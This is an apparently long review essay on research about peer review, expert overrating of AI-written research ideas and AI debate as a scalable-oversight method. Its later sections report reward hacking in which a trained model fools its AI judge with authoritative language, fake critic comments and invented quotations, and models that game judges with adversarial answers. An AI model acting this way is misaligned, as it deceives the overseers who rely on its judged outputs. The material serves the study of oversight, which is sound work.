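People who believe reviewers resist new ideas often point to famous mistakes. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". NIH reviewers told Mario Capecchi to drop the project that led to his Nobel Prize. Judah Folkman's work on how tumours depend on new blood vessels later became an important part of cancer research, but for more than a decade few scientists would build on it.

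These cases prove that experts can be badly wrong, but not that they are wrong too often. Suppose one panel rejects 1,000 strange ideas and another rejects ten, and in each case three of the rejected ideas would have succeeded. Each panel would produce three embarrassing stories like these. But if each project costs $1 million and each success brings a net gain of $20 million, funding all the rejected ideas would have lost $937 million for the first panel and gained $53 million for the second. We can't tell the two panels apart without counting the rejected ideas that would have failed.

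The lists of missed discoveries can also leave out mistakes. We know about Capecchi's project because he carried it out anyway. An older study cited by Boudreau and colleagues found that scientists abandon the research behind between a third and a half of rejected proposals. Any discoveries that research might have led to can't appear on the lists.

Journ, decisions are easier to check because rejected papers often appear elsewhere, where their citations can be counted. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, followed 331 papers that one journal had rejected and found that other journals had published 243 of them. The papers that the first journal accepted were cited more than the rejected papers published elsewhere, with a relative rate of 1.6 against 1.1. This suggests that its editors chose fairly well, although appearing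 in that journal may itself have attracted citations.

Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, judged that 78 percent of a leading chemistry journal's decisions to accept a paper were right. They point out that to evaluate this rate, one also has to know how many submissions were good enough to publish. The journal's record is impressive if only 30 percent were, but if 75 percent were, an editor who picked at random would have done nearly as well.

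Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) that NIH grants with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe the wider evidence on whether scores predict results as mixed. But scores could predict results well overall and still be unfair to novel work. If a panel scored 900 ordinary proposals accurately and 100 novel ones two points too harshly, the proposals with better scores would still tend to produce better results.

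### Noise, self-interest or limited understanding

If reviewers do mark down highly novel proposals, the remedy depends on why. Boudreau and colleagues consider three explanations.

The average score fell for highly novel proposals, but the scores were no more scattered than for other proposals. Wadley, in *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty*, reports that the journal reviewers didn't disagree more about novel papers either. If reviewers had simply been guessing, the scores would have been more scattered but no lower on average, and a funder could have reduced the scatter by adding reviewers. If reviewers deducted points whenever they felt unsure, those from more distant fields should have given lower scores, but they gave higher ones.

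Reviewers might also give low scores out of self-interest, to protect their own research from rivals. If so, they should be hardest on proposals that are both new and close to their field. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Other evidence against self-interest is stronger. Reviewers became steadily harsher as proposals came closer to their field, with no sudden jump for direct competitors, and nearly all reviewers followed this pattern. Senior and junior reviewers did not differ measurably.

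Boudreau and colleagues favour limited understanding as the explanation. On their account, experts see more of a proposal's flaws when it is close to their own field. When a proposal goes far beyond what anyone knows, experts rely on mental models that no longer fit, and misjudge it. This explains both of the main findings, but the theory is hard to refute because it attributes low scores to knowledge in one case and to ignorance in the other.

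Researchers could test whether misunderstanding causes the penalty by giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a much fuller explanation of each novel proposal. If it does, those reviewers should give higher scores. Including some proposals that experts know to be bad would make the result clearer, because a good explanation should help reviewers tell good proposals from bad ones, whereas persuasion alone would raise the scores of both.

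If the explanation is right, adding reviewers won't help much, because they will tend to share the misunderstanding. It could also explain why reviewers don't disagree more about novel proposals than about others. Wang and Veugelers found that novel papers vary more than others in how many citations they receive, with more risk of failure but also some very large successes. We might expect reviewers who could see that potential to disagree more. They may fail to notice the small chance of a very large success, which is often the best reason to fund such work.

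### Funding a sample of the rejected proposals

None of these studies can show whether the low scores were deserved, because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. A funder could find out by measuring the novelty of every application in advance, letting reviewers score them as usual, and then funding a random sample of the rejected ones. The sample would include both highly novel and conventional proposals, with the same range of scores in each group.

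If reviewers are fair, novel and conventional projects with equal scores should produce equally valuable results on average. If the novel ones do better, the reviewers scored them too low, and if they do worse, too high. The funder should also compare both groups with projects that barely won funding through the normal process, to learn whether it would gain by changing which proposals it accepts.

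The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of the conventional projects lead to something important and 10 percent of the novel ones do. The funder would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The average NIH research grant in 2021 was about $580,000, so the 860 grants would cost roughly $500 million. The NIH spent $32 billion on outside research that year, so it could afford the experiment, but it would have to defend funding proposals that its own experts had turned down.

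Funders could start more cheaply by letting researchers study their existing records. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not access rejected applications, and they report that the NIH destroys reviewers' individual scores to protect confidentiality. Rejected applicants who found money elsewhere could provide some evidence, although they are probably not typical.

The funder would also have to wait to judge the results. Wang and Veugelers found that novel papers take longer to gain recognition, and that their extra citations come from other fields. If the funder judged the projects by citations after two or three years, or asked only specialists in the same field, it could undervalue the novel ones a second time.

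## Do expert reviewers overrate AI-written ideas?

Reviewers at the medical school gave their lowest marks to the most novel proposals. Reviewers may make the opposite error with AI-written proposals and rate them too highly. In the best-known studies, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, then thought less of them after someone had tried them out.

### The 2024 comparison

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The team used a language model to put every idea into the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the restyled AI ideas from the human ones.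 Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing their source.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but chance could easily explain that difference, and the overall scores were about the same.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the experts judged the AI system's top-ranked ideas against fairly typical human ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the system sampled heavily while each person contributed a single idea. The system wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Most of the people thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own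 past ideas.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also agreed little with each other, like the safety researchers in TASTE. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

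### What happened when people tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested the ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning who had written it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months, worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five on each project.

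| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas before and after | Change | AI ideas before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. This is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

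Chance probably made the fall look bigger than it was. The 24 AI ideas started with an average score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started slightly below their own group's average of 5.1. Measured from the group averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.3. The gap is still about a point, compared with 1.8 in the table.

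The early scores were poor predictors of how a particular idea would turn out. For AI ideas, the correlation between early and later scores was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. These figures are very rough because there were so few ideas. The plausible range for excitement is about −0.64 to 0.09, so we shouldn't conclude that exciting AI ideas do worse. But a funder who had picked projects by these scores would have had little reason to expect better results than from picking at random.

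Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and newer models have far surpassed it, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to ideas from a current system. The study is more useful as evidence about reviewers, because qualified people reading proposals in their own field expected these ideas to turn out much better than they did.

### Weaknesses that appeared only in the results

Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea credit on the condition that it worked. One wrote that a project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that they might well fail. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and one AI idea for making answers more empathetic had worked hardly better than simply asking the model for empathy.

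Reviewers also became stricter about the experiments. They complained that a project had compared its method only with the weakest alternatives, used different measures from earlier work, or needed too much computing. According to Si and colleagues, reviewers had almost entirely overlooked problems such as missing comparisons and heavy computing needs when they had only the proposal to read.

Six of the AI proposals called for people to judge the model's answers, but the researchers used an AI judge instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. In one case, a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the reviewers' excitement, and its absence later counted against the project. When Si and colleagues excluded all six proposals, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

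Poor execution is another possible explanation. The researchers spent about 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, which might have hurt the AI projects a little. But reviewers rated the two groups almost the same for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

A careful reviewer could have caught some of these problems by reading the proposals. In a few minutes, a reviewer can ask what the strongest existing method is, who will pay the native speakers and whether the proposed dataset exists. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. But reading could not have revealed that the empathy method barely worked.

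### Plans for physics and cosmology

In a blind review from July 2026, human experts did not rate AI proposals above human ones. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, started with eight projects that human experts had thought of. For every project, a researcher and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51.

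The tie depends a good deal on one weak human plan, which scored 2.4. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. They also guessed the author correctly more than 70 percent of the time, so the review wasn't fully blind, and any feelings they had about AI writing could have affected the scores.

Two newer AI models reviewed the same plans and scored the AI-written ones about 0.9 points higher than those written by humans. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where AI plans got nearly full marks. If a funder replaced its panel with these models, applicants would have a strong reason to let an AI write their proposals.

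We can't tell from the study whether reviewers overrate AI ideas, because every idea was human and nobody has carried out the plans. The study suggests that polished AI writing alone doesn't necessarily win over human experts. If so, the high novelty scores in 2024 probably came from something in the ideas themselves.

### Old work in new words

Some AI-written ideas aren't new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged that 36 percent of the documents copied an existing method or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed this for 24 percent of the documents.

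Four of the 50 documents were examples that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published from their 2024 study, and two of those four were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same construction and called it a weighted adjacency matrix. The reviewers in 2024 had not noticed, though many of them searched for related work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel.

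People who expect plagiarism will find more of it, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the experts' score by two points or more. The study also had no human-written group for comparison, and human researchers repeat earlier work too. For their test of novelty checks, Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference papers for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. The conference had accepted 62 of them. We therefore don't know whether AI systems copy more than people do. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that uncredited reuse is built into the way language models generate text, which may explain why it happens but doesn't show how often.

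The hard part of detecting a copied idea is finding its source. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A language model recognised about 89 percent of the copies when shown both texts, but between 51 and 69 percent when it had to search for the original. The plagiarism service Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they tried.

An overseer can benefit from learning that a plan is a disguised copy. If somebody has already tried the method, the plan has a precedent, and the earlier results are better evidence than any reviewer's opinion. A plagiarism search can therefore also find a reference class for the plan.

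### The same move again and again

An idea can be original and still follow a formula. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified the earlier papers each had built on. They gave nine AI models summaries of those earlier papers, asked for a new idea, and compared the models' ideas with those in the published papers.

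Between 47 and 64 percent of the AI ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ones. In a sample of the AI ideas, the most common operation was to "integrate" things, which 34 percent did, compared with 2 percent of the human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that others had confused. Giving the models fuller summaries didn't reduce this tendency to connect ideas. Extended reasoning strengthened it in both models that Chen and colleagues tested that way, raising the share of such ideas from 50 to 71 percent in one of them.

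The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because a published idea has survived months of work and peer review, while the models had one attempt. A language model also sorted the ideas into types, although its labels agreed well with those of two human judges. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a fourfold difference.

A large share of the AI's ideas combined two distant subjects, which could explain their high novelty scores. Such a proposal looks original to someone who reads it by itself, and each reviewer in 2024 saw only two to seven ideas, too few to notice the pattern. A funder could check for it by asking the AI for a hundred other ideas on the topic and counting how many resemble the proposal under review.

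Expert reviewers don't always overrate AI-written ideas. In a blind comparison in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts found many AI-written research questions less original and less surprising than the others. They noted that the AI-written questions imitated the form of a research gap. AI judges had preferred those questions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that members of the public rated human ideas for consumer products as slightly more novel than GPT-4's.

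### Strange ideas that work

AI systems can also produce ideas that are unusual and effective. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, tried telling the AI less about the problem while it looked for ideas, on the theory that a full description pushes it towards familiar methods. A second stage then saw the whole problem and wrote the code. They used five models on 12 tasks with automatic scoring, and measured creativity as

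(1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the chance that the same model would produce the idea again, *u* is how well it worked when tested, and *v* is how strongly existing knowledge suggested it would work. An idea scores highly only if it is rare, useful and hard to foresee.

With the same prompt, cutting the information raised average non-obviousness (1 − *v*) from 0.61 to 0.71. The usefulness of the best 1 percent of ideas rose from 0.52 to 0.57, but that increase is about the size of the statistical error, so it is safer to conclude only that the less obvious ideas were about as useful. In one case, the AI took a method that chemists use to trace the path of a reaction and used it to find genes whose activity forms patterns in tissue. The resulting method scored 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best established method.

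Human experts could recognise this kind of strangeness. Five researchers rated 150 ideas that had all beaten the best existing method, without knowing the results or which prompting method had produced each idea. They gave the ideas from the low-information method 3.64 out of 5 for non-obviousness and those from a rival method 2.97. But they weren't asked which ideas they would have funded. By definition, an informed reader has little reason to expect a non-obvious idea to work, so a reviewer who scored these proposals by their prospects might well have rejected them.

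Xu and colleagues mean rarity among a model's own ideas, not novelty compared with the literature, so some of these ideas may have precedents too. Every task also had a score that a computer could calculate, so the researchers could try thousands of ideas and keep the few that worked, which a city can't do with flood defences.

### Do the results conflict?

The medical school's reviewers penalized novelty, while the reviewers of AI ideas seem to have rewarded it. The medical school study measured novelty by counting new pairs of subject terms. The 2024 study relied on the reviewers' own judgments, and ideas they considered more novel tended to get higher overall scores. Perhaps reviewers reward ideas that seem novel but penalize those that are really far from what they know. An idea that joins two familiar methods is easy to follow and feels fresh, but one that departs from the field's way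 of thinking may just look wrong.

The journal studies fit this account, since papers did best when they added an unusual combination to a conventional base. The novelty scores also fit it. They fell by a full point for the AI ideas after execution but did not fall for the human ideas, which suggests that some of the AI's lead was only apparent.

But no study has measured both apparent and real novelty in the same proposals, and counting new pairs of terms is a poor measure of real distance, because a routine proposal to merge two fields would create many of them. The settings also differed. The medical proposals competed for funding, while the prompting ideas were short, cheap projects in a fast-moving field where reviewers may have been more willing to take a chance. I would treat the account as the best available guess.

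If reviewers rank a worse idea above a better one, being stricter or more lenient won't help. In an invented example, they give 6 to a familiar idea that sounds new and 4 to a strange one that would work better. A funder with a cut-off of 5 would approve the worse idea and reject the better one. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would approve both, and raising it to 7 would reject both. No cut-off would select only the better idea.

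### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need to vary real and apparent novelty separately, then carry out the ideas. They could start with human and AI ideas, some close to existing work and some far from it. Before anyone scored the ideas, experts would measure that distance by searching for precedents, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. Each idea would have two write-ups with the same content, one stressing its novelty and the other describing it plainly, and each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random. The researchers would then carry out a random sample of the ideas, regardless of their scores.

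If reviewers reward bold presentation, they will give the same ideas higher scores when the write-ups are bolder. If they penalize ideas for being far from existing work, those ideas will do better in practice than closer ones with the same score. If they overrate AI ideas as such, those ideas will do worse in practice than human ideas with the same score, distance from existing work and style of write-up. People and AI systems should also get the same chance to choose their best idea from many.

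Parts of this have been done. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a way to generate coherent ideas that researchers would be unlikely to think of. People rated ten ideas from each method, and an automated system tried to carry them out, but AI judges then compared the resulting research notes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) mixes AI proposals with real papers from 2026 in a blind review, partly to learn whether AI ideas that no human has pursued are weak or just neglected. It still relies on reviewers' opinions of the AI proposals, and the reliability of those opinions is what's in doubt.

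The main weakness of the 2025 study was its small sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a final difference as large as the one it found in overall scores, researchers would need about 70 projects in each group, if scores vary about as much as they did in 2024. Four groups (human and AI, close and distant) would require 280 projects, which would cost about $745,000 at the 2025 rates of pay. AI agents, which ran the experiments for all 415 proposals in Kanke's study, could now run many of these experiments for much less. People should still judge a good share of the results, since AI reviewers may favour AI work.

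## Does debate correct judges who start out wrong?

Reviewers overrated many AI-written ideas on paper and lowered their scores only after someone had tried the ideas out. The council can't build the whole flood defence to test its first impression, so it needs another way to correct a mistake. A debate between two AI systems might provide one.

Most tests compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, often a wrong one that the researchers assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI looks much like this, because the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The council would be in the same position if it heard only from the AI that designed the flood defence.

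### Results up to 2024

In the first tests, in 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. Later tests went better when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debate helped weaker judges in that setting, and that people judged more accurately than AI models did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then showed that training models to win debates could also help judges, where earlier attempts had failed. But a hidden story makes debate look better, because a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included questions with no hidden text, and on those, debate didn't consistently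 beat letting the judge answer alone. That result matters more for the council, which can read the whole plan but may not understand it well enough to judge it.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

These studies mostly tested whether debate could inform a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether it could change a judge's mind. The paper analysed the judgements of 507 people recruited online for five experiments on ten technologies that most people know little about.

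Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had funded early research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered the specific question again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

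In the basic version, 38 of 92 people (41.3 percent) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 percent) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. If people had just guessed again, about half of the 38 who started with the right answer would have switched, so this is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth.

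However, 35 of the 54 people who first chose the false statement chose it again after the debates. The debates clearly improved on people's first answers, but the final accuracy of 57.6 percent was not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, because with only 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way.

People did worse with a single adviser than with a debate. Among 80 people who questioned one AI system, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that chance could easily explain. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debates. After questioning the adviser, 16 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 18 switched from the right answer to a wrong one. A council that heard only from the plan's designer could also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

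Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the first claim before the debate. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A reliable improvement would be encouraging because it would mean that people had corrected their general understanding of the topic as well as one answer.

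The setting was also easier than a real review because the questions didn't require long reasoning, but harder because the judges were laypeople who read about 600 words. Carro and colleagues used reliable sources to write the statements themselves, and no specialist checked what they wrote.

### Voting works better than discussion

The best results came from combining several judges' answers. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, a gain of only two groups after the debate.

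| Who decided | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after hearing a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, after reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| … who began with the right general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| … who began with the wrong general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Three people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| … most of whom began with the right general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
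| … most of whom began with the wrong general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

Voting helps only when most judges lean toward the right answer. If three judges each have a 60 percent chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 65 percent of the time. If a common misconception cuts each judge's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time. The council should therefore worry most about questions where its experts share a mistake, because a vote makes that mistake more likely to win.

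Discussion had little effect on accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking and 62.2 percent after. People who discussed the question with two AI models instead went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a gain that could be due to chance.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. The researchers built panels from copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels of three, judges who were the only one with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while those who were the only one with the wrong answer gave it up in 17.7 percent. Requiring the panel to agree cut its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of seven drawn from several different models, minorities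 with the right answer kept it more often than minorities with the wrong one, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The mixed panels also gave the judges different invented personalities, so the improvement may not have come from mixing the models. Collecting separate verdicts before any discussion is safer, as it is with human grant reviewers.

Adding more AI judges doesn't remove the need to find good ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

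### What a critic has to offer

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges individually, without telling them what to believe. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop may be due to chance. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably had little to learn because they already knew many of the facts, but that doesn't explain why the small model got so much worse.

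Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. Their judges saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle with a stronger model's proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, could agree or object. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer. The researchers could check every verdict by running the code or comparing the puzzle answer with the solution.

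The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judge also checked less. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

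Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the more capable pairs were also the ones that benefited. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by Elasky and colleagues that added mathematics, says that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. Help doesn't always improve judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who received extra assistance judged AI answers no better overall than people who only consulted the model. In the second study, experts considered much of the AI-written guidance unhelpful.

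The critic's first statement produced all of the improvement, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. This suggests the council could spend much less by paying for one careful, independent search for flaws instead of a long exchange. But its engineers would need to test each objection themselves, and the critic would have to understand waves better than the engineers do.

### When the debaters learn from the verdicts

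A model that trains on thousands of a judge's verdicts has a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses, unlike a model that argues before the judge only once. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one AI model's verdicts as the reward for training another. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

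With no critic, the model that solved the problems soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose, but its accuracy eventually fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems faulty and inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which got a higher reward whenever the solver got a lower one. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the small gap between those two. Debate was more useful for keeping accuracy near its peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall and so doesn't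 know when to stop training.

The critic needed a word limit, however. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored long objections. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made those verdicts more reliable, even though the replies depended on capital letters and accusations.

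A further experiment raises doubts that truth has the advantage in a debate. Researchers used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore be able to detect a flaw in a plan and still fail to persuade the overseer.

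*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit through training even on simple word problems, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. Developers may be right to be cautious about debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar method in production.

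### Why average accuracy can mislead

Debaters could exploit human judges too. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. In a separate 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that juries whose members have different biases might reduce the danger.

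The danger depends on which claims a debater can raise. Suppose a judge is reliable on 98 of the 100 kinds of claim that might come up. The judge would do very well on a random claim, but a debater who can always steer the argument to one of the other two kinds could win every time. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so their results measure average performance and can't show how the same people would do against a debater that had learned where they go wrong.

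Even requiring debaters to say only true things would not remove the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. In the flood case, one side might say that the joints moved freely in 95 of 100 tests, and the other that they jammed in five. Both statements are accurate but could leave the council with different impressions of the risk.

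### Advisers who are free to agree

Much of this trouble comes from rewarding AI systems for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without the contest. Two AI advisers who have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either can switch to the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and decides.

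The researchers tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers had disagreed and one was right. On average, the judges were right 19.6 percent of the time alone and 49.2 percent after a debate, which is about what they would have scored by picking an adviser at random. They were right 57.0 percent of the time after reading two independent arguments and 62.1 percent with the new procedure.

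The judges contributed very little to that last figure. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and one judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. A judge who always followed the more accurate adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the full procedure. With somewhat stronger judges, debate outperformed the new procedure by about three points.

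The method is mainly a way for two honest advisers to settle on an answer, and Jiang and colleagues say that they assume honesty. They also warn that the advisers can agree on something false. For an unprecedented plan, that is the worst outcome, because the overseer would see only their agreement. Searching for a crux is still useful. If the council learned that its advisers' whole disagreement depended on how waves reflect between the structures, it would know what to test next.

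### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments were limited to questions whose answers the researchers knew, because they needed the answers to tell whether a judge was right. Nobody knows the answer for an unprecedented plan. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both leave open whether their results carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

One substitute is to let experts supply the answers and see whether non-experts who judge a debate reach the same verdict. This works on fuzzy questions as well as crisp ones. For example, councillors could judge debates about ordinary harbour designs, and engineers could mark their decisions. Good results would suggest that debate can raise laypeople to the level of experts. They would not show that it can take anyone further, which is what the council needs if the experts are unsure or mistaken. In 1880, physicists would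 have marked a judge wrong for concluding that the aether didn't exist.

Using a stronger AI judge as the standard is riskier. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "gold-standard" model stood in for the truth while other AI judges supplied the training rewards. Some of the trained models earned high scores from the gold-standard model by learning to write adversarial answers, which also scored well on a widely used benchmark. The training would have seemed successful if the researchers had looked only at the scores.

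Experts can sometimes help even when none of them knows the answer. A heart specialist may be able to say that an illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate how accurate an AI system is. Suppose every question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system answers wrongly, it will choose the excluded option a third of the time. If it does so on 10 percent of all questions, it must be wrong on about 30 percent. But the method only works if the options include the right answer and the specialists are correct about what they exclude.

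A better test would use finished research that the models haven't seen. Researchers could collect completed but unpublished projects, give the original proposals to AI debaters, and ask judges to predict from the debates which projects worked. Experiments would then determine the correct answers, rather than anyone's opinion. The 43 projects that Si and colleagues commissioned would have been suitable before they published the results.

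Such a test would need failed projects as well as successes, but journals publish few failures. It would also need about 390 independent judgements with debate and 390 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. Even a perfect judge would predict some outcomes wrongly, because sound projects can fail through bad luck. And the test could include only ideas that somebody considered worth trying and could try safely.

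Researchers could partly allow for that last bias by measuring how novel each project was. If debate helped judges as much on the most novel projects as on routine ones, an overseer would have some reason to expect it to help with an unprecedented plan. If the benefit shrank as novelty grew, the overseer should expect little help from debate on such a plan.

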